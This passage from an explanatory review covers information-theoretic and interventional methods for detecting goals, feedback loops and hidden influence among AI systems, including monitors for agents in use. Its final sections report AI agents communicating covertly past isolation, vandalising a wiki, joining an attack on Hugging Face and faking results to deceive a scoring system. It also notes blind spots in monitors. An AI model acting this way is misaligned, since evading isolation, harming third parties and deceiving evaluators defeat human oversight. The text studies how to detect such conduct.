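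Testing every feature in a layer one at a time can be practical. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) switched off each of 4,065 features in one layer of a network trained on biological data and measured the effects in three later layers. This took 17.7 hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip. But if features have copies, removing one at a time may show no effect, and testing every pair at the same speed would take about four years.

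*FlyHack* (2026) shows that the individual effects of connections can be a poor guide to their combined effect. It tested how many of the 604 connections in models of fly vision were enough to reproduce a model's response to at least six of eight moving patterns. When the researchers kept connections in order of their individual effects and set the rest to zero, they needed a median of 320. When they instead set the rest to their average values for the same pattern, a handful often seemed sufficient. But most of those small sets contained no path from the light sensors to the output, so the average values themselves had supplied the response.

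### Changing the world to see whether the policy adapts

Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* tests for goals by intervening on the environment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, one of which is more likely to contain cheese. An experimenter changes how slippery the ice is and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. The experimenter then makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, the ice had mattered to it only because it affected whether the mouse got cheese.

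The method can separate goals within a system. In actor–critic learning, a critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. The method identifies two agents, an actor that aims for a high rating from the critic and a critic that aims for accurate predictions. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

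But in this example someone had already divided the system into an actor and a critic. An investigator with an unlabelled network would first have to propose how to divide it, and *Discovering Agents* states that its results depend on the variables chosen. A network with fixed weights may also be unable to adapt until someone retrains it. In that case it might, like the installed thermostat, count as an agent only together with the process that produced it.

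### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the need to observe adaptation. It scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices, in three steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function that might explain them.
2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from pure chance to perfect pursuit of the goal.
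3. Find the prediction that best fits the actual choices. The score is its average log probability minus that of a uniform guess.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 per cent, so the score in bits is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ = −0.722 + 1 = 0.278.

The table compares this score with the information that the cheese's position gives about the mouse's movement.

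| Mouse | Information from cheese to movement | Goal-directedness towards cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Always moves away from it | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always moves right | 0 | 0 |
| Always moves towards it, but can never get it | 1 bit | 0 |

In this simple task the two measures differ only in the last row. A system scores zero for goal-directedness on any outcome it cannot affect, but information flow into its actions can still be high. A mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because both are equally predictable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests separating the two by giving a negative sign to behaviour that does worse than chance, but information flow has no such sign.

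If the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, scores fell towards zero as the researchers made an agent's moves more random. Widening the target from one square to four reduced the score for the true goal from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its behaviour better.

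The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. A fully predictable system has the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the measure is of little use for a language model if the outcome is the model's own text. The investigator cannot calculate the score from records alone, because it requires running other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only on outward behaviour, but they hope to apply it to a network's internal states, which would bring it closer to finding a goal-directed part.

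### Is there a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no such measure is objective, partly because goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. Looking inside the mouse may not show which goal it has, because different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit, and part of what defines a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for anything yellow.

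To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that the weights are hard to read, but not that they lack the information. A network's weights determine everything it does, and running it on a few examples would show which task it had learned.

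The argument about detail is stronger, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* concedes part of it by describing its score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Experiments can still narrow the possibilities. For example, replacing the cheese with another yellow object would help distinguish between two explanations for the mouse's behaviour. Some ambiguity would always remain, as it does for the boundary of an agent. But for a developer who wants to know whether a network will resist being switched off, a description of its goal that correctly predicts what it does in new situations would be enough, even if other descriptions also fit.

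### Choosing where to intervene

Observation could still help researchers decide which parts to test. Li and colleagues recorded the activity of GPT-2 Small's attention heads as it read 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, and grouped heads whose activity was correlated. They compared the groups with a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles, which other researchers had traced by activation patching. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for a network with random weights and about 0.17 when they shuffled the role labels. Grouping heads by correlation partly recovered a known circuit without any information about its task. Li and colleagues propose using such groups to choose candidates for patching, but have not yet discovered a new circuit this way.

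Attribution patching is a strong alternative to observational rankings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how it uses gradients (the rates at which small changes in each activation would alter the output) to estimate the effects of many replacements at once. This method can also mislead, as in *FlyHack*, where reproducing the behaviour took all 604 connections when they were ranked this way, but 320 when they were ranked by true effect. A useful test would compare gradients with information measures on the same network, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared their synergy ranking only with random and redundant heads.

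Information measures may be more useful when researchers control the input. If they suspect that a network is holding some outcome steady, they can disturb that outcome at random times. Because the timing is random, any information that a later activation carries about the disturbances must come from their effects. Under the conditions of LuValle and colleagues' theorem, that information has to pass through every link in a successful response. Researchers could therefore start with the units that carry it, replace their activations, and see whether the network stops correcting the disturbance. A search of single units would miss those that carry the information only in combination.

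## Can they find feedback loops and hidden influence among deployed AI systems?

Once a company deploys a model, it can rarely intervene as freely as researchers can inside a trained network. The model's outputs reach customers, websites and other programs, and some may affect its later inputs. Other companies' models may also react to those outputs. But the company usually has logs of inputs and outputs, which are the records needed to estimate transfer entropy and directed information.

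### A model that changes its own inputs

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine whose model rates how likely each result is to be news. The model has learned from past data that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features the results with high ratings, they get more clicks, which raises their ratings further. The paper defines feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the prediction it would have made if nobody had published its earlier ones.

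An investigator could look for this loop by calculating the directed information from the ratings to later click counts. Mutual information would not be enough because, by Massey's conservation law, it also includes the model's ordinary response to clicks.

Directed information could still be zero when the ratings influence clicks, or positive when they don't. If past clicks in the log fully determine each rating, the rating adds nothing to a forecast of future clicks. The directed information is then zero, as it was for the thermostat that followed its rule exactly, even if featuring a result doubles its clicks. Now suppose the model also uses something missing from the log, such as the number of newspaper reports on a subject. More reports raise both today's rating and tomorrow's clicks, so the rating predicts clicks even if the search engine never acts on it.

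A trend in the outside world can also make the ratings appear to influence clicks. During an election campaign, for example, people may click on more news each week, and the ratings rise with the clicks. Shared drift of this kind made learning agents that had never met appear to influence each other. Shuffling the ratings within short blocks of time would correct for a slow trend, but it could also hide a loop that raises clicks slightly each week for months.

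A feedback loop can even create the trend. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a system that learns repeatedly from an environment its own outputs have altered, so the data have no fixed distribution. The paper proves which distributions the process approaches under positive and negative feedback, and reports experiments on two synthetic data sets.

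*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies feedback loops by which part of a decision-making system the final decisions affect. It also notes that a system may behave better with feedback than without it. An investigator who finds a loop therefore still has to work out what route it takes and whether it is harmful.

### Adding noise to a live model

Wager and colleagues avoid these problems with a small intervention:

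1. Calculate each prediction as usual, add a small random number, and publish the sum.
2. Record the model's next prediction for the same item.
3. Test whether the next prediction depends on the random number, after adjusting for the original prediction.

The random number can affect the next prediction only by changing something outside the model that later becomes an input. Trends and unrecorded causes cannot produce a false link between the two, because they do not depend on the random number. The investigator also does not need to know the feedback's route.

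In the simplest case, the next prediction equals what it would have been without feedback, plus β times the published prediction. The standard error of the estimate of β is then

s / (σ√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the variation that the original prediction does not explain, σ is that of the added noise, and n is the number of predictions. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is about 0.006. A feedback strength of 0.1 would be about 16 standard errors from zero, although each random number would give only about 0.002 bits of information about the next prediction. An influence can therefore be tiny in bits and still be easy to detect, if the investigator controls its source.

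The evidence for the method comes from simulated feedback. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 historical records from a search-engine classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other models. They used half to fit the classifier and added artificial feedback to the rest. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules that generated it broke one of the method's assumptions. It also worked in six further simulations, one of which had no feedback.

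*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) adds that the engineers who run the model should give other teams only the noisy prediction, never the original. Otherwise another program might use the original, and the noise would not pass through that part of the loop. The method assumes that feedback depends only on the latest prediction, so a slower loop would need a different test.

The same idea could apply to language models, which already choose their words partly at random. A developer who saved the random numbers used to make those choices would have a record of noise that nothing in the outside world had influenced.

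### Monitoring an agent by bi-predictability

A 2026 proposal monitors a known loop for signs that it is breaking down. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define bi-predictability as

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)],

where S is what the agent observes, A is its action and S′ is the next observation. P is the information that the observation and action together give about what follows, divided by the sum of the three entropies. It cannot exceed 1/2, because the shared information can be no larger than H(S′) and no larger than H(S) + H(A).

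In *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), a monitor calculates P over a sliding window of recent steps. It also calculates the uncertainty about the outcome given the observation and action, the uncertainty about the observation and action given the outcome, and the difference between these two uncertainties. The monitor learns the normal range of all four measures and raises an alarm if any moves more than three standard deviations from its average.

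The monitor was tested on 21 trained agents that controlled a simulated running robot. The 168 trials covered eight kinds of disturbance, such as changed gravity or noisy sensors. The monitor detected 89.3 per cent of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. A monitor that used only the agent's reward detected 44.0 per cent, with a median delay of 184 windows.

Part of this advantage may come from having four measures instead of one. If each measure were normally distributed and independent from window to window, at least one of the four would cross its threshold by chance after a median of about 64 windows, compared with about 256 for a single measure. Real windows overlap and the four measures are related, so chance alarms should be rarer. P alone had a median delay of 74 windows, which was also shorter than reward's. A fair comparison would still require both monitors to have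 the same false alarm rate.

Hafez and colleagues also found that P averaged 0.33 in the trained agents, compared with about 0.47 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions. They interpret the lower value as an informational cost of agency. P must stay below 1/2 when actions depend on observations, because the entropies of S and A then partly count the same information twice. But short records can produce similar figures. If no observation, action or outcome occurs more than once in a window of N samples, each has an estimated entropy of log₂ N bits. The estimated mutual information is also log₂ N, so P is exactly 1/3, or exactly 1/2 if there are no actions. For the pendulum, Hafez and colleagues sorted each of four variables into 16 levels, which gives 65,536 possible states, far more than a window of 300 steps could fill. The averages are therefore weak evidence for a cost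 of agency, though a change in P could still be a useful warning.

P also cannot show whether a loop exists. In the model room, P is 0.177 for the working thermostat, the one wired in reverse, the one with a loose wire, and the one whose action is set by a coin toss regardless of its readings. P is the same because, in all four cases, the observation and action together give 0.531 bits of information about the next reading, and the three entropies add up to 3 bits.

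Hafez and colleagues also tested the measure on conversations. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talked with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for 85 to 200 turns, while the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of subject and irrelevant remarks. The monitor detected every insertion. P was significantly correlated with a measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's quality ratings in only 15. P therefore seems to follow the wording of a conversation more closely than its quality.

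### Coordination without messages

Several agents can also influence one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of agents that could not exchange messages. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. If every agent lowers its guess by 5 after hearing "too high", the total drops by 50 and may overshoot the target, so a group does better if its members respond differently from one another.

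Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with an occupation, personality and values. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One test measured how well the group's error predicts its own next value, beyond what the individual agents predict:

I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁),

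where V is the group's total error and Xₖ is agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target. A positive value indicates synergy, but redundancy among the agents lowers the result and can hide synergy. A second test used partial information decomposition to find the synergy between each pair of agents. A third measured how much three agents together predict about the group's next error, and whether they predict more than the best pair among them.

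Riedl compared the results with those from two kinds of shuffled data. One broke the link between each agent and its guesses, to test whether agents had settled into distinct roles. The other shifted the agents' time series relative to one another, which kept each agent's pattern but removed the alignment between agents.

The table gives p-values for two of the tests after corrections for bias and for trends over time.

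| Prompt | Group error predicts more than the agents do separately | Three agents together predict the group's error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.974 |
| Persona | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.846 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

All three prompts produced signs of synergy, but only the third produced groups in which the agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error. Even in those groups, the guesses of three agents predicted no more than those of the best pair. Agents also differed from one another most consistently under the third prompt. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused these differences. The choice of prompt did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave similar results, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

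Statistical links like these could mislead anyone searching logs for hidden messages. The agents had no private channel, but their behaviour was linked because they all received the same feedback and each affected the total that determined it. The links were also hard to detect in any one group. In the uncorrected version of the first test, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, which a company with one unusual group of agents could not do.

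### Measuring influence in text

Riedl's agents produced numbers, but most deployed language models produce text, which has far too many possible values to count. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano solve this by using a language model to supply the probabilities. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), they define semantic transfer entropy from speaker Y to speaker X as

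E[log₂ p(X's next message | everything said so far) − log₂ p(X's next message | everything except Y's messages)].

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give a language model the whole conversation, and record the probability it assigns to each token of X's next message.
2. Repeat this, but block the model's attention from X's next message to Y's recent messages.
3. Subtract the second log probability from the first, and divide by the number of tokens.
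4. Average over X's messages.

If a token has a probability of 0.4 when Y's messages are available and 0.05 when they are not, it contributes log₂(0.4/0.05) = 3 bits. Blocking attention keeps every other message in place, whereas deleting Y's messages would also change how the model processes the replies to them. However, some of Y's content may still reach the prediction through those replies.

Goodall and colleagues found that information flow differed in the directions they expected. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. In 133 recorded therapy sessions, the flow from therapist to client was 0.76 bits per token in good sessions and 1.62 in poor ones, though only 23 sessions were poor. The therapy aims to draw out the client's own reasons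 for change, so a therapist who dominates the conversation is a bad sign. Some persuasion techniques, such as telling personal stories, were associated with lower flow, so the measure does not show how persuasive a speaker is.

The experiment closest to AI agents used 3,000 artificial conversations between flexible and rigid speakers. Flexible speakers had a slightly higher information flow to their partners, at 0.52 bits per token compared with 0.46 for rigid speakers. But GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each conversation in response to a single request, so the measure detected a pattern in one model's text rather than influence between separate agents.

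The size of the flow also depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities. For the same conversations, the flow from flexible to rigid speakers was 0.513, 0.394 and 0.443 bits per token with three models, although the same direction was stronger in each case. Goodall and colleagues accept that a causal interpretation requires stationarity and no hidden common driver, and that real conversations may meet neither condition.

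An investigator studying an AI agent may be able to intervene if they have the agent's own model and the complete input it received. They can delete a message from that input and recalculate the probability of the agent's next action, which shows how much the message changed what the agent was likely to do. With any other model, the calculation measures only how much the message helps predict the action.

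### Logs of agents in use

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) applies transfer entropy to groups of agents while they are working, to detect attacks in which a harmful instruction reaches one agent and then spreads. It estimates the influence between each pair of agents separately for messages, shared memory, tools and program execution. Each estimate measures how much the source's activity predicts the target's, given a running average of the target's past. The system raises an alarm when total influence grows and spreads in a pattern typical of such attacks. Venkatesh and colleagues report that it detected benchmark attacks more accurately and earlier than content filters and language-model judges, while adding less than 1 per cent to running time.

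*CASPIAN* uses "causal influence" to mean only directed prediction. A running average may also leave out part of the target's history, which can inflate the estimates. The more serious limitation for finding hidden influence is that *CASPIAN* considers only links on a map of which agents can affect one another. If that map shows two agents as isolated, the system does not check whether they are communicating.

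In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) studied logs from an incident in which agents communicated without permission. Over about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to pass on answers to research tasks. To test whether different agents tended to edit the same page at about the same time, Murtuza counted such pairs of edits and compared the number with counts after shuffling the agents' names.

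The first version of the test gave a p-value of about 0.0005, but it would have done so for any data. Murtuza had accidentally kept only pairs of edits by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as coordination, and shuffling the names could only lower that count. The corrected test found the opposite, that edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict (p < 0.001).

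The agents were nevertheless passing information to one another. Murtuza searched the text for words the agents used to relay messages and found matches in 4,320 edits, or 31.6 per cent of the total. An agent that posts several times in a row creates many same-agent pairs, which can outweigh the pairs created when one agent answers another. Agents also repeatedly vandalised the wiki's front page, and a volunteer moderator restored it at least nine times. Edits to that page could be close together because several agents were reacting to the moderator, not to each other.

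People can also act as a hidden common driver. If one person tells two agents to promote the same idea an hour apart, the first agent's posts will predict the second's even if neither reads the other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as having over two million registered agents and no human users in the interaction loop. But people set up the agents and may tell them what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot show how far people prompted the platform's early activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour.

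### Shared models, shared documents and short records

Agents built on the same model are especially likely to produce this kind of false link, because their shared weights make them respond alike to changes such as a news story, a software update or a new instruction from the operator. The weights themselves do not vary, so they cannot create a statistical link without such a change.

A shared document can have the same effect as the coin tosses behind the two displays. If two agents act on the same status file and one reacts a minute after the other, the faster agent will appear to influence the slower one. To correct for this, the investigator would first have to know that both agents used the file.

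Conversations between models also drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), all six models tested offered less counter-evidence late in a conversation than early on, with Claude Haiku's score on this measure falling from 0.189 to 0.003. If two models both argue less as a conversation goes on, they will appear to influence each other, even if each would have done the same with any partner.

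Records of individual agents are also short and irregular. An agent may send a few hundred messages, seconds or hours apart, and stop when its task ends. If an investigator sorts 200 messages from each of two unrelated agents into five types, Kirkley's formula gives a false transfer of roughly 0.3 bits, even with only one step of history. Counting events per minute would make the steps regular, but it would leave most minutes empty and lose the order of events within busy ones.

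Pairwise tests also miss influence that two agents exert only in combination, like the two switches of the staircase lamp. Agents could do this deliberately by having one post an encrypted message and another post the key.

An operator can avoid many of these problems by adding something random, as Wager and colleagues did. For example, the operator could put a random six-digit code in a file that only one agent can read. If another agent later repeats the code, information has almost certainly passed between them, because shared models and shared news could not explain the match, and a guess would be right only once in a million attempts. The test would miss agents that passed on other information but left out the code, so the operator could also randomly vary something useful, such as a fact needed for the task, and check whether other agents' choices change with it.

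### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. Many of them found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software repository. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

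This case combines most of the difficulties. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one model, and the rest ran on another. Many had impossible tasks, so they had similar reasons to look for a way to cheat. Operators had launched them in batches, so they reached similar stages at similar times. Even if the isolation had worked, the agents' actions would probably have predicted one another's.

Testing every pair would also have been impractical. The 1,200 agents form 1,438,800 ordered pairs, so testing each at the 5 per cent level would give about 72,000 false links if no agent influenced another. A Bonferroni correction would require nearly 29 million surrogates for each pair.

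Ordinary logs gave much more direct evidence. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed that a channel existed and which agents had used it. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. A simple check for files that one supposedly isolated agent had written and another had read would have been more useful for discovering the problem earlier than an estimate of transfer entropy.

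An information measure could have helped when nobody knew which channel to check. Some agents also communicated through outside services that the main record did not cover. If two agents' actions were linked in a way that their recorded messages and shared inputs could not explain, the operator would have had a reason to look for another channel. To judge whether such links were unusual, the operator would have needed a comparison group with the same model, tasks and starting times, but a separate copy of the repository for each agent. Papadopoulos and Psannis used a similar control when they compared learning agents from separate matches.

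The measures might also have helped investigators find the messages that mattered most. The logs show that an agent read a message, but not whether the agent would have acted the same way without it. The best test would be to rerun the agent from that point with the message removed, but METR could not do this for the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Semantic transfer entropy can use a different language model, so investigators could have used it to rank messages by how well they predicted the readers' next actions, then read the highest-ranked ones. This would have been useful because the record was too large for people to read, and METR relied on AI agents that made frequent mistakes.

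The transcripts themselves would have limited the accuracy of any such ranking. They had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them, and an error in the order of two events can reverse the apparent direction of influence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scoring system. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but an estimate of information flow from such logs would include faked actions as if they were real.
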